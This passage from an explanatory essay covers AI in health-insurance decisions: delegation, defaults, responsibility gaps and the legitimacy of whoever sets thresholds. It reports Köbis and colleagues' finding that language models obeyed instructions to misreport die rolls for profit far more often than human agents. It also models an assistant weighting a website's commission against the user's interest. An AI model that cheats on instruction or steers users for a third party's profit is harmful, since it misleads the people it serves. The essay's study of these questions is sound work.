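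Jiang and colleagues measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen case where the event happened as more likely than one where it didn't. Guessing scores 50%. The one-billion-parameter version of Lang1 averaged 85.2% over the five tasks and scored at least 76.7% on each, so it was fairly good at predicting refusals. The best general model without extra training, DeepSeek R1, scored at most 71.1% on every task except predicting death. Newer general models might do better, but the researchers found that good predictions depended on training with past outcomes, and a patient has only his own, while hospitals and insurers have thousands.

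The intended use helps patients. If the model predicts a refusal, staff can look for missing documents before they send the claim. The stroke patient might otherwise lose his rehabilitation because nobody had recorded that he could walk unaided before the stroke. But Jiang and colleagues warn that a hospital could also use the predictions to select patients. If it avoided people whose insurers seemed unlikely to pay, those people would lose care without a refusal that they could appeal or that would count in the refusal rates.

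The contest could also make the files less informative. In an invented example, an insurer that approves every complete file receives applications from 100 patients who need rehabilitation and 100 who don't. At first, 80 of the patients who need it have complete files, and so do 20 of the others. A hospital model then helps staff raise those numbers to 98 and 60. Eighteen more patients get care they need, but the insurer also pays for 40 more unnecessary courses of rehabilitation, and the share of its approvals that go to people who need treatment falls from 80% to 62%.

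The insurer would then have a reason to demand more evidence. At a small hospital without a model, 80 out of 100 patients in need still have complete files, but perhaps only 60 of them could meet the new requirement. Approvals would fall by a quarter, although nothing about the patients had changed. Both sides could behave reasonably and still leave patients at poorer hospitals worse off. The insurer could limit this by relying more on evidence that is hard to improve by rewriting, such as a standard walking test.

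Patients can benefit from AI even without a prediction model. A general language model can already write a competent letter for either side, as the growth-hormone case showed, and this could make appeals much easier. If patients appealed half of the nursing facility refusals instead of 18%, and still won 95% of the time, there would be 57 reversals per 1,000 requests instead of 21. The success rate would probably fall as people with weaker cases appealed, and insurers could automate their replies. More appeals would still give insurers better evidence of where their thresholds were wrong, but other patients would benefit only if insurers then corrected those thresholds.

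## How delegating the choice moves power and responsibility

A patient who asks a language model to write his insurance appeal still decides whether to send it. He gives up some control if he lets the model send appeals for him or decide how forcefully to argue. He gave up more when he joined a plan whose insurer sets the threshold for approving his care. All three are delegation, but they leave different people in charge of the setting.

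### Three ways to delegate

Suppose the stroke patient has to choose an insurance plan for next year and uses a comparison website's assistant, which runs on a developer's model. He could tell the assistant what he wants and let it enrol him. He could also let it infer from his past conversations how much financial risk he would accept. Whichever plan he joins, he leaves its insurer to set the threshold for rehabilitation.

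| What he delegates | Who can see the setting | Who can change it | Who profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model acts on his instructions | He sees his own instructions, but not the website's or the developer's | Each of them can change their own part | He saves time, and the website may earn a commission |
| A model infers his settings | The website, and he only if it shows him | The website, and he only if it lets him | He avoids a questionnaire, and the website gets data and a customer who is less likely to leave |
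| An institution chooses the settings | The insurer and its contractors | The insurer, within the law | The insurer, and perhaps members through lower premiums |

When a model infers the settings, users may get more personalisation than they want. For *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues asked 1,200 Americans in 2025 which kinds of question they wanted a chatbot to personalise. They also had 800 people paste standard questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. On most of the topics the two studies shared, the answers varied between users more than the survey suggested people wanted. The comparison is rough, because it sets the share of people who wanted personalisation against the share of recommendations outside the five most common, and some of the variation could be random. The researchers had also told the people using their own accounts to switch personalisation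 on.

Control over personal data may not protect people much either. Wang and colleagues found that users were twice as likely to hand over their chatbot's stored memories if they received an extra $0.40.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists have long studied what goes wrong when one person (the *principal*) relies on another (the *agent*) who has different aims and whose work is hard to observe. For example, a homeowner wants pipes that will last, but the builder wants to finish cheaply, and the pipes will be hidden behind a wall. The homeowner can inspect the work before the wall goes up, hold back part of the fee, or look for a builder who takes pride in good plumbing.

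*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) applies this to language models that shop for people. The user is the principal, but the developer's design choices shape how the model behaves. The model also can't observe what the user really wants, so it has to guess from prompts, earlier conversations, past behaviour and demographic details. It would have to guess even if the developer were perfectly loyal to the user.

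The comparison website adds another company with its own aims. The patient wants a cheap plan that covers rehabilitation, the website wants commission, and the developer wants a model that businesses will keep paying for and that won't embarrass it. Suppose plan A is worth $1,000 a year to the patient and plan B is worth $900, but the website earns $300 if he joins B and nothing if he joins A. If the assistant gives each dollar of commission a weight *w* compared with a dollar of benefit to the patient, it recommends B when

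900 + 300*w* > 1,000,

that is, when *w* is more than 1/3. The patient sees a decent plan and a plausible explanation, but not *w*. To discover the problem he would have to compare the plans himself, which is the work he wanted to avoid.

The homeowner's remedies work less well here. Nobody can withhold a model's fee, so any financial pressure has to fall on the companies. The patient's main way to apply it is to leave, which he has no reason to do unless he notices the problem. A change to one model also affects everyone who uses it, whereas a builder cuts corners in one house at a time. Reusens and colleagues cite early evidence that AI shopping agents concentrate purchases on a few products, and that updating a model can shift market shares substantially. A developer could therefore redirect a great deal of spending without persuading customers.

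### Menus and defaults

Even if the patient chooses the setting himself, whoever decides which options he gets can still determine the outcome. Suppose his insurer lets members choose an approval threshold of 40%, 50% or 60%. His chance of success is 30%, so the insurer will refuse his rehabilitation whichever he picks.

Chatbots offer much wider menus than this. OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI* describes settings where users can write in their own words what traits they want ChatGPT to have, how it should talk to them and what rules it should follow. It adds that different users may get very different answers, "very much by design". But OpenAI still decides which text boxes to offer, and its training limits how far the model will follow what people write in them.

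The default matters most for people who never open the menu. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared opt-out, where people got an option unless they declined it, with opt-in, where they had to ask for it. Opt-out raised uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, and by an average of about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. With an effect of that size, an insurer with a million members would get about 270,000 more of them onto its preferred setting by making it the default.

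Results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten showed no significant effect, and in two, making an option the default led fewer people to choose it. Defaults had more effect on consumer decisions than on environmental ones, and more when people took them as a recommendation or as the status quo. A default in a health assistant could easily look like medical advice, so it might be especially strong. However, the search for studies ended in 2017, so it could not have included today's chatbots.

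In *The Limits of Defaults*, White et al. (2021) found across four experiments that being the default gave an option a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. A hospital patient who must agree to a discharge plan by the afternoon is therefore more likely to accept the default than someone choosing a phone contract over a weekend.

Two surveys suggest that many people leave a chatbot's default settings unchanged. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that 74.8% of people who used a chatbot at least once a week said they did not change its default tone. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) surveyed 116 people who used both ChatGPT and their university's own chatbot. Of these, 78.4% knew they could switch the university chatbot to a different model, but only 41.4% had done so, which is little more than half of those who knew.

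Neither figure is proof that the default influenced people, since many may have liked what they had. A chatbot's tone also matters much less than a coverage threshold, and people might try harder when more is at stake. But people seem to want more control than they use. In *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a survey about the hidden instructions companies give chatbots, 60% of participants wanted to be able to see these instructions on first use and 47% wanted to control them from a settings page. Wang and colleagues note that earlier research found a similar gap between wanting control over personalisation and acting to get it.

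A company can therefore offer every user a choice and still decide what most of them get. It can also change the options later, as Tesla did when it removed its custom speed control. So being able to change a setting does not show that users are in control. This does not make defaults wrong, because someone has to choose them, and it can be sensible to trust a good one.

### Wanting a result without choosing the means

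The form of a setting can affect what people are willing to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested honesty with die rolls. Participants saw ten rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so an honest report paid 35 cents and reporting ten sixes paid 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them and instructed it in one of three ways. The percentages below were about the same in two experiments, with 597 and 801 people.

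| Method | What the participant decided | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | What to report after each roll | 95% |
| Explicit rules | What the program should report for each possible roll | 75% |
| Training examples | Which of three sets of past reports the program should learn from | 50% |
| A goal | Where to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

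Köbis and colleagues attribute this to people's wish to think of themselves as honest. People can't avoid knowing that they are cheating when they write "if the die shows 1, report 6", but a dial lets them choose profit and leave the program to work out how.

The percentages may exaggerate the differences between the methods. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a person choosing at random would have been honest about 14% of the time with the dial and 33% of the time with the three sets of examples. However, the main findings held when the researchers looked at the numbers that participants' choices led to instead of these categories. The researchers had not expected explicit rules to reduce honesty, but it fell from 95% to 75%.

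In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating, much the same as with explicit rules, and they did not ask for significantly more of it from machines than from human agents. But the models were more likely to obey. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79% of the time, while about half of the human agents refused, even though refusing cost them money. In a similar test where cheating on a tax took money from the Red Cross, the models still complied more often than people.

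A general reminder about fairness did little to stop most of the models from misreporting the die. The most effective measure was a flat ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions. Newer models have replaced all four of those tested, so these rates may no longer apply. The results for the dial have not dated in the same way, because they concern what people ask for.

An insurer's managers can also give the system either a rule or a goal. A manager who writes "refuse rehabilitation if the chance of success is below 50%" has to recognise that patients like the man with a 30% chance will go without. One who tells the system to cut spending on rehabilitation by 10% may cause the same refusals without thinking about them. The target that naviHealth reportedly gave its staff, to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, also specified a result without saying how to achieve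 it. Patients could misuse goals too, since a model told only to "get my claim approved" might exaggerate the patient's symptoms.

The experiments give a good reason to prefer settings that make the setter state who will lose what. The percentages would probably differ in an insurance office, because a refusal isn't a lie and a manager doesn't pocket the savings directly. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding designs that make it easier for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret an instruction.

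In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, by contrast, groups cooperated more when machines acted for them. The tasks may explain the difference, because selfishness in that game risked a shared loss, whereas cheating at dice always earned more money. When people can choose their agent, they may also delegate to get selfish results. The same paper describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who had to choose someone to divide money for them tended to choose whoever would give the least away. Köbis and colleagues also found that participants preferred agents with a record of dishonest reports.

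### Shared values and permission to act

If a principal can't watch an agent closely, an agent with the same values seems the next best option. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether shared values are enough for people to let an AI act. The researchers gave 121 people a values questionnaire and built three AI advisors for each person. The first recommended what the person's values seemed to favour, for reasons the person shared. The second made the same recommendation for different reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite.

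After reading the advisors' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, participants most often wanted advice from the one that shared their reasons but disagreed with their decision (40%, against 31% for the advisor that matched on both). This is some evidence against the idea that people only want a model to agree with them. The preference disappeared when participants considered giving the advisors new tasks, such as screening job candidates or dividing up a charitable donation. At this stage participants could also reject all three advisors, and they did so in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about who could draft a message, and 38% of choices about who could act for them.

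The figures for consulting and acting are directly comparable because they came from the same six tasks. An advisor that matched on both counts was available every time, so sharing a person's measured values was not enough to get permission to act. This evidence is limited because the tasks were hypothetical and because the researchers inferred from the questionnaire which decision each person would favour, so the "matching" advisor may sometimes have been wrong about what they wanted. Participants also let some advisor act in 62% of cases, so they did not generally refuse to delegate.

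Participants may have been sensible, since eight replies are little evidence that an advisor shares someone's values, and even a friend with identical values can write a bad apology. Park and colleagues suggest that willingness to delegate may also depend on who is responsible for the result and whether the person can review or correct it. The third of participants with the strongest values rejected every advisor in 41% of drafting choices, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest. People who care most about their values may therefore be the least willing to hand decisions to a personalised model, even though they might seem to gain most from one.

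### "Let users decide"

Kostick-Quenet (2025), in *A caution against customized AI in healthcare*, argues that developers have their own reasons to leave settings to users. Deciding what information a model should prioritise is difficult and controversial. Kostick-Quenet describes the answer from OpenAI's Sam Altman as "let users decide", and points out that this relieves developers of that decision while making their products more appealing. If a user then gets bad advice, the developer can say that the user chose the settings.

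In Kostick-Quenet's medical examples, the user is usually the doctor. A radiology tool might learn which abnormalities a radiologist likes to see first, and note-taking software might learn what a physician usually writes down. Doctors may trust and use such tools more. But if a radiologist's preferences leave out something that predicts disease, the tool could hide it, and note-taking software could carry a physician's biases into records that other doctors rely on. Patients could then be harmed by settings that their doctors chose and they never saw. Kostick-Quenet accepts that some customisation is useful but wants hospitals to limit how far tools accommodate doctors' preferences and to audit the effects on patients.

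Paternalism has drawbacks too. If developers refused to let users decide, they would have to make value judgements for everybody, such as how much pain a patient should accept. Restricting choice can also make people's work feel less meaningful. Park and colleagues cite research in which restricting choice reduced people's sense of autonomy even when their performance improved. A developer that controlled every setting would be easier to blame, but it would also have much more power.

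The criticism is strongest for settings that affect a model's factual estimates, and much weaker for those that affect how much weight it gives a recovery. Developers could leave value judgements to users and still be responsible for their own part, including the options offered, the default, and whether each setting works as labelled.

### How responsibility for a refusal can disappear

Suppose the stroke patient's insurer refuses his rehabilitation, and he never walks unaided again. He valued a success at four times the cost of a failed course, so a 30% chance was easily good enough for him. In this invented case, four parties contributed to the refusal:

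| Party | What happened | What they can truthfully say |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It trained a model that weighs success and failure equally unless told otherwise | The insurer could have changed this |
| Insurer | It deployed the model without testing what weights it used | A qualified clinician reviews every refusal |
| Reviewer | She had four minutes, saw "not medically necessary" and signed | She followed the insurer's procedure |
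| Patient | He was too ill to appeal before the deadline | He had a right to appeal and did not use it |

All four statements are true. This man lost his treatment because of an assumption that his recovery was worth no more than the cost of a failed course, yet nobody decided that it was. Philosophers call this kind of case a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine contributes to a harm and no person seems to have had enough knowledge or control to deserve the blame.

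Each party also relies on the others to catch mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly recommends refusing care to 100 patients, and reviewers overrule it in 20 cases. If 18% of the other 80 appeal and 95% of those appeals succeed, as in the nursing facility figures, about 14 patients get their care and 66 don't, despite human review and a right of appeal. Reviewers may catch even fewer errors if they trust the model too much. *An AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Antibiotic Therapy in Sepsis (KINBIOTICS)* lists this tendency, called *automation bias*, among the risks of AI in health care.

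People involved in medical AI disagree about who should be responsible for it. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, most developers and health professionals thought the parties involved would have to share responsibility. Patients looked to the health system or their own clinician, and mostly wanted to know who would help them if a prediction was wrong. Focus group participants in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* also expected their doctor to check the AI's work. That would be hard for a doctor who can't see the insurer's model. The insurer's reviewer can see the model's recommendation but has never met the patient.

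Shared responsibility is reasonable, but it easily becomes nobody's responsibility unless each party has a definite share. In the invented case, the shares are not very hard to work out. The developer should have disclosed the equal weights. The reviewer should not have signed a review she had no time to do, though her employer decided how much time she had. The insurer has the weakest excuse, because it chose the model, could have tested it on past claims, had records of every refusal and kept the money. The patient did nothing wrong. The apparent gap in responsibility is partly a gap in the records, because he would need to know who left the weights unchanged to complain to the right party. Whether the law would help him is a separate question.

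### Who benefits from having a choice

Choice also helps some people more than others. Wang and colleagues describe a *double bind* for marginalised groups. Without personal information, a chatbot gives them generic answers that suit the majority, but with information about their race, gender or sexuality, it may stereotype them. Both problems appeared in the 2025 tests. ChatGPT suggested Italian and Mexican food to nearly everybody, although many users wanted suggestions that reflected their culture. It also gave men and women different haircut recommendations, which few would mind, and possibly different credit card recommendations, which could be illegal discrimination. People whose tastes are close to the average can accept the generic answers and avoid the risk of being stereotyped.

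Saying what one wants also takes skill. When Wang and colleagues asked people to write instructions about what a chatbot should personalise, many answers were too vague to act on, such as a request to personalise "where a unique response is required". Someone who has worked with software or insurance forms would probably do better.

In a shared insurance pool, people who don't use their settings may have to pay for those who do. Suppose 1,000 members pay equal premiums, and the insurer adds a more generous review setting that anyone can switch on for free. If 250 members switch it on and each receives an average of $400 more care a year, worth $400 to them, the extra care costs $100,000 and everyone's premium rises by $100. The 250 who switched are $300 better off, and the other 750 are $100 worse off. If people with more time, education or help are more likely to switch, the setting transfers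 money to them from everyone else.

Charging $400 for the generous setting would stop the transfer, but would favour people with money instead of people who know how to use the menu. Improving the default would help the 750 without requiring them to do anything, but whoever sets the default would still decide what counts as an improvement.

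## What gives someone the right to choose a setting

An insurer could choose a better default for its members and still have had no right to choose it for them. Suppose the head of claims at the stroke patient's insurer thinks that a recovery is worth no more than the cost of a failed course. The insurer's model follows this preference perfectly and refuses everyone with less than a 50% chance of success. To show that the patient should accept his refusal as properly made, the insurer would need an argument like this:

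1. The model decides as the head of claims prefers.
2. The head of claims is entitled to decide how much a recovery counts for the people affected.
3. Therefore, those people should accept the model's decisions as properly made.

Testing the model can support only the first premise. Using a kinder person's preferences, or the average preference of 10,000 members, would not give anyone the right to choose the setting, because whoever picked that person or decided to take the average would still need the right to do so.

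Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, separates three questions about power: what someone uses it for, how they use it, and who has the right to hold it. He argues that when companies try to align models with human values, they address the "what" question at best, because they decide alone and in private what counts as safe. Lazar calls the right to hold power authority, while Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, call it legitimacy. They agree that using power well does not give anyone the right to hold it.

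Automating a decision doesn't always require a new justification. Laws already authorise insurers to decide claims, and Stone and Mittelstadt assume that a company using a power it legitimately holds needs no further permission. Automation does need a new justification when the software gives power to someone else or changes the power itself. For example, when American courts began to use COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk, its maker Northpointe gained influence over who stayed in jail before trial.

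Johannes Himmelreich argues that AI creates no new need for legitimation in institutions that already coerce people. He seems right about an insurer that only copies its existing threshold into software. But if UnitedHealth used nH Predict to override doctors, as the families suing it allege, the program's designers gained a say in patients' care that no legislature had considered.

### Possible sources of authority

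Consent is the most familiar source of the right to choose a setting. If a patient freely lets someone else decide, that person's power extends the patient's freedom instead of limiting it. For the consent to be valid, the patient must know what he is agreeing to and have a reasonable alternative. Stone and Mittelstadt think automated decisions often meet neither condition, because people may not know a system is in use and may have no other option. Poorer people usually have the fewest alternatives, so they would be the most likely to face systems they had not validly accepted. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent works at best for low-stakes decisions.

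Nyrup (2021) points out in *From General Principles to Procedural Values* that even perfect consent can settle a trade-off only within one patient's own values. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some governments wanted contact-tracing apps to store data centrally, partly for research, while security experts feared breaches of privacy. Individual consent could not settle this, because if enough people share their data, software can often infer private facts about those who refuse. Requiring everyone's consent would let one person deprive all the others of the benefit. A simple majority vote could override people with good reasons to object, such as the gay activists who opposed the reporting of HIV infections by name in the 1980s because they feared discrimination.

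Owning a model gives nobody authority over the people it affects, just as owning a car does not entitle someone to decide how much danger cyclists should face. A developer might claim the right to choose a setting because it built the model, and an insurer might claim it because it bought the model. Ownership does settle many other choices, and Lazar accepts that people may decide as they like within their own domain.

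A contract is a better basis, because the person affected has agreed to it, but it may not settle the disputed point. If the stroke patient's policy promises "medically necessary" rehabilitation without specifying whether a 30% chance is enough, he and the insurer can both cite the same clause.

Experts often make better decisions than other people, but this alone does not give them the right to decide for others. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of an excellent investor whose friend spends impulsively. The investor would manage the friend's money better, but has no right to take it over. Some philosophers partly disagree. Joseph Raz argued that people have reason to obey an authority if they do better by following it than by relying on their own judgement. This is plausible when everyone agrees on what doing better means, but a specialist's knowledge of a patient's chances does not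 settle how much his recovery is worth.

Lazar favours democratic authorisation, as do Stone and Mittelstadt. On this view, the main objection to power is that some people decide for others, and democracy addresses this by giving everyone equal influence. Voters need not set thresholds themselves, because a legislature can fix the limits and leave technical choices to experts, as it does when it licenses insurers without deciding individual premiums.

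Stone and Mittelstadt admit that wealth and education give some citizens more influence than others, but reply that a process can confer some legitimacy without being perfectly equal. A harder problem for coverage decisions is that voters may never have considered whether the threshold should be 20% or 50%, even though a law that lets insurers decide claims authorises them to have one. If people all over the world use a developer's model, it isn't clear who the voters would be.

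The right to choose a setting might also rest on reasons that everyone can accept. The philosopher John Rawls held that a state's power is legitimate if it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that this approach can settle details, such as how to balance jailing people who would not have reoffended against releasing people who would. Reasonable people can accept the same considerations and still weigh them differently. A fair procedure is meant for this situation, because people who disagree about the answer may still agree on how to decide.

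### The legitimacy problem for insurers

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin took this approach to health insurance in *Limits to Health Care* (1997), whose subtitle refers to "the legitimacy problem for insurers". *Moving Towards Accountability for Reasonableness* (Wagner, Samaha and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem as deciding when people should accept the moral authority of those who set limits on care.

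Daniels's theory of just limits holds that health matters morally because it protects the range of opportunities open to a person, and that a just society gives its citizens a fair share of these. The theory rules out some limits, such as those that discriminate by race, but leaves many others open. Rid, in *Justice and procedure*, discusses one of Daniels's examples, an expensive chemotherapy that gives two more months of life to about 60% of patients with advanced cancer and no other options. Treating 100 such patients would add about 120 months of life. Suppose the same money could instead give 20 other patients an extra year each, or 240 months. Someone who wants the most health for the money would treat the 20 patients, while someone who thinks desperate people deserve a last chance might fund the chemotherapy, and neither would be mistaken about the facts. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability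 for reasonableness*, concludes that it is easier to establish a fair process than to agree on principles.

An insurer could object that its members accepted its limits when they bought the plan. This objection has some force for the stroke patient, because he could have chosen traditional Medicare, which rarely requires prior authorisation. But he probably did not know about a 50% threshold when he enrolled, and he was already in hospital when he learned of it. Leaving the plan at the end of the year would not get him this year's rehabilitation. The objection is weaker for an American worker whose employer offers a single plan, because that worker has much less choice.

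According to Crooked Timber's *Justice in health care* (2004), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted society's spending on health to match what people would choose for themselves, looking ahead from youth, if they had a fair share of resources and knew what very good doctors know. Few people buy insurance under those conditions, so an ordinary purchase falls well short of Dworkin's test. But the test does not provide real consent either, because somebody has to estimate what people would have chosen.

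Daniels and Sabin's answer, *accountability for reasonableness*, sets four conditions:

- *Publicity*: people can find out what the decision is and the reasons for it.
- *Relevance*: fair-minded people who want terms that everyone can accept would agree that these reasons bear on the decision.
- *Appeals*: people can challenge a decision, and new evidence or arguments can change it.
- *Enforcement*: voluntary or public regulation ensures that the decision-maker meets the other three conditions.

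An insurer that met these conditions would publish its 50% threshold and explain that it gives a recovery and a failed course equal weight. It could justify this by the cost to other members, but not by the fact that few patients appeal. The patient could dispute both his 30% estimate and the equal weights, and someone outside the company would check that the insurer took such challenges seriously. This would end what the philosopher Leonard Fleck calls "invisible rationing". A review of his book *Just Caring* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes such rationing as pervasive in American health care.

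The patient might still think the insurer had chosen the wrong ratio. The conditions require only that a decision respond to all the relevant concerns, which Nyrup describes as a weaker standard than being right. People can accept an acquittal after a fair trial even if they believe the defendant was guilty. But legitimacy still depends partly on results, because people would have reason to doubt a procedure that kept producing terrible decisions.

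### Extending the conditions to medical software

Nyrup argues that the same conditions suit digital health. Medical ethics has concentrated on a clinician and a patient, who can settle a trade-off through informed consent, while public health ethics deals with institutions whose decisions affect whole populations. Diagnostic software often resembles a public health measure, even when a doctor uses it on one patient, because a hospital has chosen it for all its patients.

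Legislators could therefore let organisations that design or use such software decide how much privacy is worth and how many false alarms are acceptable, but require them to do so through a procedure that meets the four conditions. Some health systems already have committees of this kind for rationing, and Nyrup suggests widening their remit or creating similar bodies inside technology companies and regulators.

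Others have proposed additional conditions, such as hearing from everyone affected and helping less powerful people take part on equal terms. Nyrup adds one for technology, which is to ask whether a tool addresses the right problem. For example, an American algorithm used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how much care they needed. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because the health system had spent less on them. A committee that debated only the cut-off for extra help would have missed this error, because the error was in what the score measured.

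The extension would be difficult in practice. Israel's rationing committee reviews its list once a year, but a language model has too many adjustable instructions for any committee to deliberate about them all, and it may change every few months. A committee would have to concentrate on the instructions that determine outcomes, and someone would need the authority to identify them.

### Whether fair procedures give fair results

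Rid asks whether decisions that meet Daniels's conditions are fair, leaving aside whether they are legitimate. She compares his procedure with three others. In roulette, any result is fair if nobody has rigged the wheel. If the person who cuts a cake must take the smallest piece, the procedure reliably produces the equal shares that people already consider fair. A criminal trial also aims at a result whose correctness doesn't depend on the procedure, but sometimes fails to reach it.

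Accountability for reasonableness matches none of them. It differs from roulette because Daniels would reject a decision that violated fair opportunity, and from the cake and the trial because his theory doesn't identify a single correct answer on the chemotherapy. Rid proposes *constrained pure procedural justice*, in which principles of justice exclude some options and a fair procedure chooses among the rest.

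This makes the quality of the procedure very important, and Rid thinks the four conditions are not enough. An insurer could pay for the chemotherapy from January to June because desperate patients deserve a chance, then refuse it from July because the money would do more good elsewhere. Both decisions could fall within the permitted range, yet patients with the same illness would get different treatment. She therefore wants conditions requiring consistency, impartiality and public involvement, along with clear voting rules and active efforts to tell people about the limits.

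A defender could accept all these additions and keep the basic idea. No procedure guarantees fair results when people disagree about what fairness requires, and rejecting procedures would leave the decision to whoever had the power. As the example of the trial shows, a decision can also be legitimate without a guarantee that it is fair. This is a good reply on legitimacy, but the defender who gives it concedes that a patient can still have a justified complaint about the content of a properly made decision.

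The relevance condition is harder to repair. Charlton and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical canary*, point out that people disagree about fair procedures too, and that deciding which reasons are relevant brings back the moral questions the procedure was supposed to avoid. Wagner and colleagues asked seven experts which of 17 possible criteria should count in coverage decisions, and a majority supported 13 of them. All seven wanted to consider how well a treatment works compared with alternatives, but only four clearly supported counting costs outside medicine, such as lost work. Agreeing that a criterion is relevant also doesn't determine how much weight it should get, and that weight decides the stroke patient's case.

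Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, objects that the framework gives cost-effectiveness too large a role, which is unfair to individuals whose interests lose out to those of a group. An insurer could follow all four conditions and still refuse the chemotherapy every time because the money would help more people elsewhere. Daniels relied on a procedure partly because people disagree about whether such an outcome is unfair or merely unfortunate.

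### Evidence from Israel's committee

For more than two decades, Israel has used a committee to decide which treatments receive public funding. Every year, companies, doctors and others submit hundreds of applications to add treatments to the list that the four non-profit health plans must provide. The committee has 18 to 20 members. About half come from the ministries and health plans, and the rest are expert doctors and public representatives, who usually include an ethicist and a Jewish cleric. The committee ranks each treatment separately, then compares the highest-ranked ones within a fixed budget.

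*Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees* (Assor and Greenberg, 2022) assessed this process through 70 interviews and 119 public documents. Of the 110 press articles among the documents, 68 supported the committee's legitimacy and four disputed it. Supporters mostly praised its professionalism and openness. The committee had begun to admit journalists and publish transcripts around 2010, after years of accusations in the media. One journalist recalled that reporters had imagined the worst until they found "a pretty boring, straightforward process".

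The committee nevertheless fell well short of Daniels and Sabin's conditions:

| Condition | What the committee did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Published its decisions and transcripts of its discussions | Transcripts came months late, and the group estimating costs met in secret |
| Relevance | Used evidence that people widely trusted | It had no patient representatives and no ranking of its official principles |
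| Appeals | Heard challenges to its first rankings | Nobody could appeal against its final recommendations |
| Enforcement | Worked under a health ministry protocol | Nobody enforced some of the existing rules |

Committee members feared that patients' representatives would favour their own diseases. Assor and Greenberg reply that expert doctors may also favour their own fields. A court that considered the lack of patient representation ruled that patients already had a voice through another council, but in practice that council approved the recommendations without meeting. Only one of the 30 committee members interviewed said the official principles had informed his decisions.

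Assor and Greenberg conclude that the framework has empirical support, since people praised the committee where it met the conditions and criticised it where it did not. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one committee, and more than half of the interviewees were its members or staff. The committee was also popular even though it offered no final appeal. Its popularity may have depended less on the four conditions than on the impression that experts, not politicians, were in charge.

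### Being accepted and being entitled

Many social scientists use "legitimacy" to mean public support. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) defines it as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that those who hold it use it rightfully. On this definition, even a perfectly benevolent AI system could face a legitimacy crisis if the public rejected its authority. Abiri wants recognised public institutions to set the rules, officials to explain them in terms familiar to the people they govern, and everyone affected to have a real chance to challenge them.

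These proposals overlap with Daniels and Sabin's conditions, but Abiri wants people to accept power, while Daniels and Sabin want to establish when people should accept it. If the stroke patient's insurer kept its threshold secret and nobody complained, its authority would be secure in the sociological sense but morally unjustified. Conversely, voters might reject a careful, open committee because it refused a popular drug.

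Stone and Mittelstadt give reasons to expect such mismatches with automated systems. People tend to stop questioning services they use every day, computers seem objective, and companies can keep their methods secret. Volkswagen and Enron also had good reputations until their misconduct came to light. Public opinion still matters in practice, because a company that needs customers' trust may change its behaviour to keep it.

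Lazar's account of algorithmic power gives another reason not to rely on acceptance. He distinguishes *extrinsic power*, which sets limits from outside, from *intermediary power*, which shapes how people deal with each other from within. A law is mainly extrinsic, since people can break it and risk a penalty. A search engine or chatbot can exercise intermediary power by determining which options someone encounters. Language and custom also shape people's options on a vast scale, but nobody can rewrite them at will, the way a company can change its system for billions of people at once.

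To isolate this kind of power, Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual city whose software makes it impossible to break the rules. Nobody there needs to obey or threaten anyone, but people would still want to know what gave the designers the right to choose the rules. The stroke patient could be subject to a milder version of this power. He can appeal if his insurer refuses inpatient rehabilitation, but if a health assistant never mentions it because of a default setting, he has no refusal to appeal and may be satisfied with the advice.

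Lazar and Abiri both conclude that the Oversight Board, which Facebook (now Meta) created to review its decisions about users' posts, improved how the company used its power but did not justify its having that power. Lazar finds the board's decisions often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but the board has its role only because the company gave it one. Similarly, an excellent ethics committee would improve how an AI developer chose settings without giving the developer the right to choose them.

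### Four setters compared

*Who decides who goes first?*, an article on allocating health care, argues that the choice of decision-maker should depend on who can meet the requirements of a fair and legitimate decision. The tables below use this approach to judge how well four possible setters would typically meet Daniels and Sabin's conditions. The entries are not measurements.

In the first table, the insurer has already agreed to pay for the stroke patient's rehabilitation. The only remaining question is whether a 30% chance of recovery is worth six weeks of exhausting exercise.

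| Setter | Publicity | Relevance | Appeals | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | He owes nobody a public explanation | His own reasons are enough | He can change his mind | The law protects his right to refuse |
| Insurer | It could publish its view | Its savings have no bearing on what he should endure | He would have to argue with a company about his own body | A regulator could supervise the process |
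| Developer | It may not disclose its default weights | Its default reflects other people's values | He can change the default only if the product allows it | It mostly follows its own policies |
| Public body | It can publish guidance | Evidence about success is relevant, but average preferences are not his | He could ask for a review | The law could require one |

A public body could meet all of these conditions and still have no right to make him exercise. The conditions apply to people who must decide for others, and nobody needs to decide this for him. So it would be a mistake to give the choice to whichever setter had the best procedures.

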